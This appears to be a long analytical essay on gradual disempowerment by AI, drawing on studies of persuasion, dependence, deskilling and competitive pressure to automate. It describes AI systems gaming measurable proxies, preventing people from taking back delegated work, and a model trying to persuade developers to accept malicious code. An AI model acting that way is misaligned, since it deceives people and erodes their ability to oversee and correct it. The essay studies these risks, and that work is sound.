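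In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a whole society might go through a series like this. He argued that trial and error makes AI systems good at goals that people can easily measure, and less good at the goals those measures stand for. Police forces, for example, can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. At first people notice and correct such problems, but eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to fix. People do get richer for a while, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. Christiano thought there might be no moment when most people recognised that something had gone wrong. A state that tried to slow down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

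This is worse than the first calculation, in which voters could have seen the loss by comparing the present with the past. If the police system also produces the crime figures, that comparison will look reassuring. Christiano also imagined military leaders who keep their formal authority but discover, only when they issue an order, that nobody carries it out.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the gradual stage in Christiano's account would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI systems mostly did what they wanted would use them to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would soon lose nearly all control over the future. In the same exchange of comments, Christiano agreed that the gradual stage could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps around a year, and that his account was misleading on this point. The example of twenty acts, spread over fifteen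 years and several elections, may therefore allow people too much time. If the whole series took a year, most voters would get no chance to judge it at an election.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar claim about governments that deal with visible crises and neglect slow changes. Officials would defend each step as a rational response to technical constraints, and by the time the loss of power was visible they could no longer undo it. In Sahoo's simulation, they reach that point in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 with some of the usual ones. Sahoo chose the simulation's equations to express the theory and did not use records of real institutions, so the results are not independent evidence for it.

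### When agreement to the steps does cover the result

A defender of gradual delegation could reply that voters can follow a trend over fifteen years. Quinn's self-torturer can do this too. He compares all the settings every week and still finds each offer attractive. Seeing the trend does not tell him where to stop, but it does affect how responsible he is for the outcome. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each earlier step, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He ends up in the same agony, but they do not think he was irrational. By the same reasoning, a country that kept good records, discussed them at elections and carried on anyway has a much weaker complaint about the result than one that had no means of knowing.

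Good records can also reveal losses too small to feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman report a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and writes down how painful each one seems. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should treat the second as slightly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now. That objection has little force when a parliament counts how often officials overturn the systems' decisions, because what it is counting matters regardless of how anyone feels. However, the count may fall because the systems have improved or because officials have stopped checking.

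A second defence is that people can, and often do, consent to an open-ended process without knowing where it will lead. A patient may sign a form that allows the surgeon to deal with whatever he finds during the operation. Her consent covers an unexpected repair to the organ he is treating, but it does not allow him to take a healthy kidney for someone else. Similarly, voters who support a policy of moving public services to AI wherever it does better have probably agreed to the first act and the fifth, and perhaps to the tenth. It is much less clear that they have agreed to give up the power to end the policy.

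Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. So open-ended consent is a good defence of reversible delegation, but it covers an irreversible handover only if people knew beforehand that the process might lead to one.

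The defence that people can stop at any step is the strongest of the three. Tenenbaum and Raffman base it on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No single afternoon's work is necessary to finish a book, but someone who always finds something better to do will never finish it. A rational writer must therefore work often enough, and may work on any given afternoon even though skipping it would do no harm. The self-torturer has two such projects, earning a good sum of money and living a life relatively free of pain. He may stop at any setting that leaves him acceptably well off on both counts, without showing that it is better than the next one.

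This is useful to a member of parliament. The supplier's lobbyist may tell her that the twelfth act gives up no more control than the eleventh, which she supported, so she has no consistent reason to oppose it. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, she doesn't need one. She can refuse because she wants to keep enough control and can only do so by refusing some acts. Their view also gives a response to Michael Bratman, who thinks the self-torturer should choose a setting in advance and stick to it. They see nothing irrational in planning to stop at 25 and then stopping at 26, if 26 is still acceptable. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, treats the question of when it is rational to revise an earlier intention as the first of three approaches to such cases. Bratman, Tenenbaum and Raffman all think the self-torturer has good reason to stop before the end.

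However, unless people really had the power to stop throughout, that power does not show that they accepted the result. Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that the self-torturer faces no uncertainty and fully controls the outcome. He is also one person, whereas a parliament's members change, and each group can leave the stopping to the next. Bratman's fixed limit may therefore suit a parliament better than an individual. Even if parliament refuses the twelfth act and every later one, stopping does not restore the 22 of 100 points it has already lost, and the chance that the first eleven acts are all reversible is about 0.57.

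People may also lose the power to stop partway through. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated enough work to AI systems, the systems are collectively much more powerful than humans, who have no other way to get the work done. The systems could also prevent people from taking the work back. If that happened after the fifteenth act, the votes on the last five would show very little about what the country wanted. The earlier votes would still count as consent to the earlier acts.

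### Measuring work and measuring control

People can also lose the power to stop by watching the wrong measure. Suppose an AI developer lets its own systems take over some of its research and publishes the share of research that the systems lead. The share rises from 5% to 30% in six months.

The company measured a product it sells, so outsiders may want to check the figures. Humans still supervise the work and can reject any of it, so this is delegation rather than a handover.

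The defences of gradual delegation mostly hold in this imagined case, because outsiders can follow the trend and the staff can still take the work back. But a rise of 25 percentage points in six months is a reason for caution, because it leaves outsiders little time to respond. The figures also measure how much work the systems do, not how much control people keep. Supervisors could still check everything carefully when the systems do 90% of the work, or gradually stop reading what they approve while the share stays at 30%. How often supervisors reject or change the systems' work, and how closely they check it, would be better measures of control.

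## How well can AI persuade people, and is agreement won that way valid?

The companies that sell the systems to the imaginary parliament could have used AI to argue for each of the twenty acts. Whether that would invalidate the agreement depends on how AI changes people's minds as well as how often.

### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data.

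In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, such as a version of Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok, and the researchers did not tell participants which. They measured the persuaders' effects against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

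| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

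Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The average shift of 13 points therefore included people who changed sides, not just people who became a little surer of what they already thought.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants talked either to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The money was real, but it was a small sum that the researchers had only just given to the participants, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave if they had to give up something they had long relied on.

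### Where the advantage came from

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The best-prepared humans were 43 debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points, but its lead over them fell to zero when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

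The longer messages carried more claims, with unrestricted AI making about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied.

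An earlier, larger set of experiments reached a similar result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and found that supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect.

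Fact-checking showed that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to emphasise information, and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In a short conversation, it would make about 22 claims, of which about 30%, or six or seven, would be false.

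The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive, though its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims.

### Would the effect last, and would anyone listen?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts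 in moral judgement grew over two weeks, but that trial had only 53 participants, so its result is little more than a reason for further research.

The participants in these experiments had also signed up for paid research and had to stay for at least two exchanges. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people $1 to chat with it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Their chatbots ran on older models and were only about as persuasive as campaign videos, but a better model would not by itself attract more people.

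The effect of AI persuasion on a vote depends heavily on how long it lasts and how many voters are exposed to it. Suppose the country holds a referendum on the twentieth act, which gives AI systems the final say, and 40% of voters support it while 60% oppose it. If every opponent talked to a persuasive AI the day before the vote and 48% of them changed sides, support would rise to about 69%. If they talked to it ten months before the vote and only 14% of the gain remained, as in the follow-up, support would be about 44% and the act would fail. If only one opponent in a hundred had the conversation, support would stay close to 40%. The example favors the AI, because some of the 48% might have changed their minds anyway and nobody is arguing for the other side.

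These limits would protect a country less well against a handover than against an ordinary campaign. A company that already runs the welfare system does not need to advertise, because claimants have to use its chatbot. A parliament has at most a few hundred members, whose job includes reading briefings. The fading of the effect also offers less protection when a decision is irreversible, because a majority for the twentieth act needs to last only until the vote.

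### Nobody has tested persuasion to hand over control

There appears to be no published experiment on whether AI can persuade people to give up control to AI. The nearest is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, most of them about policy. Of the 65 proposals discussed, 34 concerned chatbots, such as how human-like they should be. Nobody had told the models to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation had changed their views. This doesn't show that AI can persuade people to give up control, because someone can change their mind about how a chatbot should talk without having any view on whether it should run a court.

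*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) is less directly relevant. It tested whether the autonomy of an imaginary AI assistant affected support for banning advanced AI, but nobody argued with the participants. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged the threat but not yet studied it systematically. They mention an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade people working on an open-source project to accept malicious code. This shows that a model may try to talk people out of a safeguard, but not how often it would succeed.

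The existing results could overstate or understate how well AI would persuade people to accept a handover. People might resist much harder when the subject is their own power than when it is one of ten ordinary policies. But the 2026 experiments found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more, and few voters know much about automated budgets. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that chatbots convince moderates more easily and may entrench people with extreme views. If so, the most persuadable voters would often be those who decide a close vote.

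### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Being persuaded does not normally invalidate consent. If a patient agrees to an operation because her doctor gave her good reasons for it, her consent is better than it would have been without them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rational persuasion as appealing to reason and argument, and manipulation as exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts in a way that weakens their control over their own thinking.

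The distinction is hard to draw in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits subliminal advertising, but people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, which are also manipulative. Radim Belohrad defends a revised version in which only the intention needs to be hidden. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the proper norms of belief, desire or emotion. On this view, a salesman who invents a deadline manipulates his customer because he wants her to feel an urgency that he knows the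 facts do not justify.

Participants in the AI experiments could read the arguments and answer them, so the influence was not hidden, but the intention to persuade sometimes was. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much hiding the intention matters. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to AI, and the rest saw the notice plus the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

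Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI notice, and 6.3 points among those who also saw the instructions. The notice probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to AI. People who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments. This matches a remark by Susser and his co-authors, quoted in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), that when we learn we have been manipulated "we feel played".

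The experiment does not quite support the conclusion that about half of the effect was manipulation and half was honest persuasion. People who learn that someone wants to persuade them may reject good arguments along with bad ones, so part of the effect lost to disclosure may have been legitimate. The instructions also revealed several things at once, and the order to conceal the goal may have annoyed people more than the goal itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they warn that the effect of disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. Still, the 6.3 points that remained after full disclosure look most like valid agreement, and anyone running a campaign that depends on hiding its purpose has to explain why people would object to knowing it.

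Arguments can also manipulate by what they leave out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who supports abortion rights and is discussing them with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he wanted to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant and has not agreed to let her choose it for him.

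Breakey allows an exception where the listener has a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as with a salesperson, a politician or a lawyer in court. He also excuses a speaker who leaves something out for lack of room. These exceptions don't cover every chatbot. A supplier whose system makes 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot say it lacked room. A member of parliament expects the supplier's lobbyist to be one-sided, but she may treat a briefing from the state's own budget system as neutral. If the supplier had set up that system to omit the case for keeping human officials, the briefing would manipulate her even if every sentence were true.

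*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a different objection, raised by Farbod Akhlaghi, that even rational persuasion can be wrong when a choice will change who a person becomes, because it may violate her right to discover that for herself. This is plausible for a friend's decision to have children. A handover would also transform people's lives, but the objection is harder to apply there because a country cannot make a shared decision without its citizens trying to persuade one another.

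### Too many claims to check

Suppose the supplier is open about its purpose, and its chatbot wins people over simply by producing more claims than any human opponent could. One view is that the resulting agreement is valid. Consent does not require equal skill in debate, and a patient can consent to surgery even though her surgeon knows more than she does. More information may also leave people better informed. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens receive balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in groups. The AI conversations tended to move opinion on the proposals in the same direction as the polls had. But those conversations were not meant to win people over, and unlike the polls, they did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

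The opposite view rests on the finding that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If people would have been just as convinced by worse evidence, their agreement is manufactured. But this finding is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little weight, a larger number might make a listener more likely to hear the one argument that matters to her, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

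The data do not show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for consent. In the first two, people respond to reasons, some of which may be false. In the third, they use a shortcut that anyone with a fast enough machine can exploit, and on Noggle's account a supplier that knowingly relied on it would be manipulating them.

Even if people are responding to reasons, six or seven falsehoods in a conversation could still invalidate their consent by deceiving them. That would depend on whether the falsehoods mattered to the decision, just as a patient's lawsuit over a risk her doctor did not mention depends on whether the risk mattered to hers. A false statistic about waiting times might not change anyone's vote on the twentieth act, but a false assurance that a later parliament could repeal it probably would.

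A large number of claims is therefore a problem mainly when people have no realistic chance to check them. A voter can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, but a parliamentary committee with three months and its own staff could, as long as the staff don't rely on the same supplier's AI.

### When one side has the best persuader

An election does not become invalid because one party has more money or better speakers. Unequal access to persuasive AI might seem similar, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The 2025 experiments support their point to some extent. After extra training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

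But equal access would not solve the problem, because the companies that build the best systems also decide which positions those systems will argue for. In most political contests the supplier is an outsider, but in a vote on a handover it would be asking for power while also providing the chatbots for both campaigns. It could influence the result in its favor without lying, for example by having its systems decline to argue that a country should keep human judges.

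Each voter's consent might still pass the individual tests, since she may have heard mostly true arguments, known who was making them and felt free to vote no. But the vote could not show that the case for the act was better than the case against it, because voters never heard the other side argued equally well. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power, since it gets people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. One-sided persuasion gives the supplier much the same power even if no individual voter has been manipulated. For a more reliable result, a parliament could delay the vote until opponents had an equally capable system that the supplier did not control.

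## Does reliance on AI weaken people's ability to refuse it?

Persuasion affects whether people want to refuse an AI system, while dependence affects how hard it is to refuse. Dependence can take at least three forms: emotional attachment, loss of skill or judgement, and institutional lock-in, in which the old way of working no longer exists. A man who confides in a chatbot every evening may find it painful to give up. A welfare official who has let software assess claims for ten years may no longer be able to assess them herself or tell when the software is wrong. A claimant may dislike the software and know the benefit rules by heart, but she has to use it if the welfare office has closed its counters.

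Attachment to an AI system makes a person's alternatives harder to choose, even though they are still available. Loss of skill makes the alternatives worse, and people who can't do a job are also badly placed to judge how well a machine does it. Lock-in removes the alternatives for everyone, including people who never relied on the system.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of dependence in ordinary use. The researchers used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

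On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife without her noticing. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she then submits. In that last case, she understands the issue and knows what she values, but her action does not fit her values.

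A chat transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and explains her illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own best interest.

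Deference is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS.

Severe potential was rare. The most common form, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would do this in about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

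Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted or acted on a false belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

Users who sent messages that Claude had written for them, often to partners or relatives, frequently regretted it at once, but most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it. The same difference appeared in a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got better ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users regretted an action were rated well below average. Approval seems to fall when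 people notice that something has gone wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to find out whether people had freely accepted an AI system. However, the users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

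None of these figures measures whether people could stop using Claude, though a separate rating for reliance comes closest. Reliance was rated severe if a user could not function without AI, as happened in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than one in 300. Some of the most reliant users consulted Claude before almost every action and worried about message limits. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter of users had no working support from other people, so giving up Claude might leave them with nobody to turn to. Because Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, they could not tell whether Claude had displaced other people or whether lonely people were more likely to turn to it.

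### Trust in an assistant that is wrong

People can also lose the ability to refuse well if they cannot tell good advice from bad. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, which used 671 psychology students, the advisor was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, it was right about all of the first four questions they discussed, and for others it was wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

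The table gives the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Participants | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the correct answers as they went | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the correct answers as they went | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

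Without feedback, constant errors did not make participants less likely to follow the assistant. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be chance. With feedback, participants learned to distrust the bad assistant, although 61% of unsure participants still followed it. They had little reason to prefer their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

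In the fourth experiment, which compared AI advisors with human ones, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good track record also helped the AI more than it helped the humans. Participants were poor at explaining bad advice. When an assistant was always wrong, they rated it about equally likely to have made mistakes and to have been instructed to mislead them.

The participants were students answering quiz questions with little at stake, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted about a minute on average. But the results are relevant to Bentham's Bulldog's proposal that AI systems should earn high-stakes powers through a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work. In the third row of the table, two-thirds of participants gave up a correct answer they were sure of because an assistant that had been right four times told them something false. Trusting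 an advisor with a good record is reasonable, but it makes it easier for a system that has earned trust honestly to mislead people later.

The twenty acts also differ in how soon feedback arrives. The tax office can check within months whether the audits chosen by AI found unpaid tax. A country may not learn whether its automatic air defences work until somebody attacks it.

### Flattery

A flattering assistant might weaken refusal differently, by encouraging whatever the user already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to flatter them more.

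The ordinary chatbot flattered participants, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. It still brought their decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. Participants also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more flattering chatbot brought decisions together less, but it did not push them apart compared with deciding alone. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

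This seems to conflict with the high ratings Claude's users gave riskier conversations, but both results may be right. Users may like the amount of validation they already get without wanting more. The riskiest conversations were also about relationships, where people may want support more than they do when choosing investments. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a flattering AI were less willing to repair a personal conflict than those who talked to a more critical one. The experiment had no group that decided without AI, so it does not show whether the flattering AI left people worse off than no advice.

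So a mildly flattering chatbot probably still gives people useful reasons to reconsider most decisions. But an experiment made up of single conversations cannot show how months of validation would affect someone who had come to depend on it.

### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

The best field evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, some of which can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the system was in place, they used it for some procedures but not others.

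The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that looked only at the 1,443 procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the fall.

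Later studies have not confirmed that doctors lose skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Experienced doctors found them in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the final phase, so the study could have missed a small loss of skill.

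Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. That may be part of the explanation, but a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also measured unassisted work while AI was in use and reports no decline over three years. It covered a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The Norwegian researchers warn that doctors may naturally improve over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

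Together, the three studies are mildly reassuring about professionals who already have a skill and keep practising it. In all three, doctors still performed colonoscopies without AI. Doctors at a hospital that used AI for every procedure would lose that practice, and new doctors there might never learn to work without AI. If the hospital later wanted to drop the system, its managers could truthfully say that patients would suffer, even if the system had caused the doctors' lack of skill.

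### The GPT-4o protests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which many users valued for its warmth. Users protested online, and some described the change as losing a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only a very small share of users still chose it.

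The protests show that some people become attached enough to an AI system to fight for it, and that a company may give way to them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the public would resist switching AI off. The protesters were a self-selected group, and most of them wanted one chatbot in place of another made by the same company. OpenAI could still withdraw the model throughout, and eventually did. A government that wanted to shut down an AI welfare system might face more opposition, because claimants would lose their payments as well as a system they were used to talking to. It might also face less, because few people are likely to become attached to a welfare system.

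The case also shows that dependence can leave people with little say over a system they want to keep. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so an attached user without a subscription had to pay or go without. A supplier that knows its users can't bear to leave can raise its price or change its terms. McGregor's view of coercion, which focuses on dependence, may fit this case better than Wertheimer's, since OpenAI probably had no duty to keep offering the model.

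Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that harm from chatbots often comes from the course of a relationship rather than any single reply. Signs of such harm include distress when the system is unavailable and handing it important decisions. But they oppose removing emotional warmth from all chatbots, because it comforts some isolated people, who might otherwise move to less regulated systems. Their argument is philosophical, but it suggests that taking a system away is not always safe, and that a user's distress at losing it may be a good reason to withdraw it slowly.

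### Relying on doctors and maps

Defenders of AI can point out that people depend on others for almost everything without losing the right to stop. A patient who can't treat her own illness may still refuse an operation. A driver who follows her phone's directions can turn it off, and it may have taken her to places she would never otherwise have tried to find. Stopping may be unpleasant, but few people think a happy marriage is involuntary because ending it would be unpleasant. If AI gives good advice, relying on it may also leave people better informed, as it did in the experiment on flattery.

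This is a good reply to anyone who treats heavy use as proof that consent is invalid. It works because patients and drivers have alternatives. The patient can get a second opinion, and professional rules require both doctors to respect her wishes. The driver can read the road signs. If the highways authority took down the signs because nearly everyone used a phone, she would still have the right to turn hers off, but she might not be able to find her way home without it.

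### When the old way of working is gone

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that institutions will resist human decisions once AI makes better ones. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after their own interests. The AI he imagines acts in humanity's best interests, so people would have to choose between making worse decisions for themselves and giving up control.

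The comparison assumes too much, because a conservatorship normally requires showing that a person is incapable, not just that someone else would decide better. Krook also claims that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, but many people who willingly take orders at work would disagree. Still, he identifies a real difficulty for the imaginary parliament, since a member who wanted to return the courts to human judges might have to defend longer delays and more mistakes, at least for a while.

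As a rough illustration, suppose the courts have 1,000 clerks when they stop training new ones, and 8% of those remaining leave each year. After fifteen years, about 290 are left. If parliament then wants to restore the workforce, and each experienced clerk can train one newcomer every three years, the courts will need about six years to return to 1,000, even if nobody else leaves. If all the clerks had gone, nobody would be left to train new ones.

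The numbers are invented, and retired clerks or foreign experts could speed up the restoration. AI could probably help with the training, though parliament would then depend on the system it was trying to replace. But six years is longer than the five years between elections. Members who voted to restore human courts would have to face the voters while cases were still piling up, and the next parliament could abandon the attempt before it was finished.

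## Is competitive pressure to automate coercion if nobody is coercing?

The courts in the imaginary country ran out of clerks because of decisions their own parliament had made. A company can lose the option of relying on people without deciding anything if a rival automates first and takes its customers. Managers in this position often say they had no choice. If they are right, their agreement to hand decisions to AI looks doubtful, but nobody has threatened them, and it is hard to say who has wronged them.

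### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, sell the same service. Each can keep humans in charge of its decisions or hand those decisions to AI. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two firms' owners, with Ash's figure first.

| | Birch keeps humans in charge | Birch automates |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps humans in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ash automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

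If Birch keeps humans in charge, Ash gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If Birch automates, Ash gets 1 by keeping humans and 2 by automating. Ash does better by automating in both cases, and so does Birch. So both automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless someone can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

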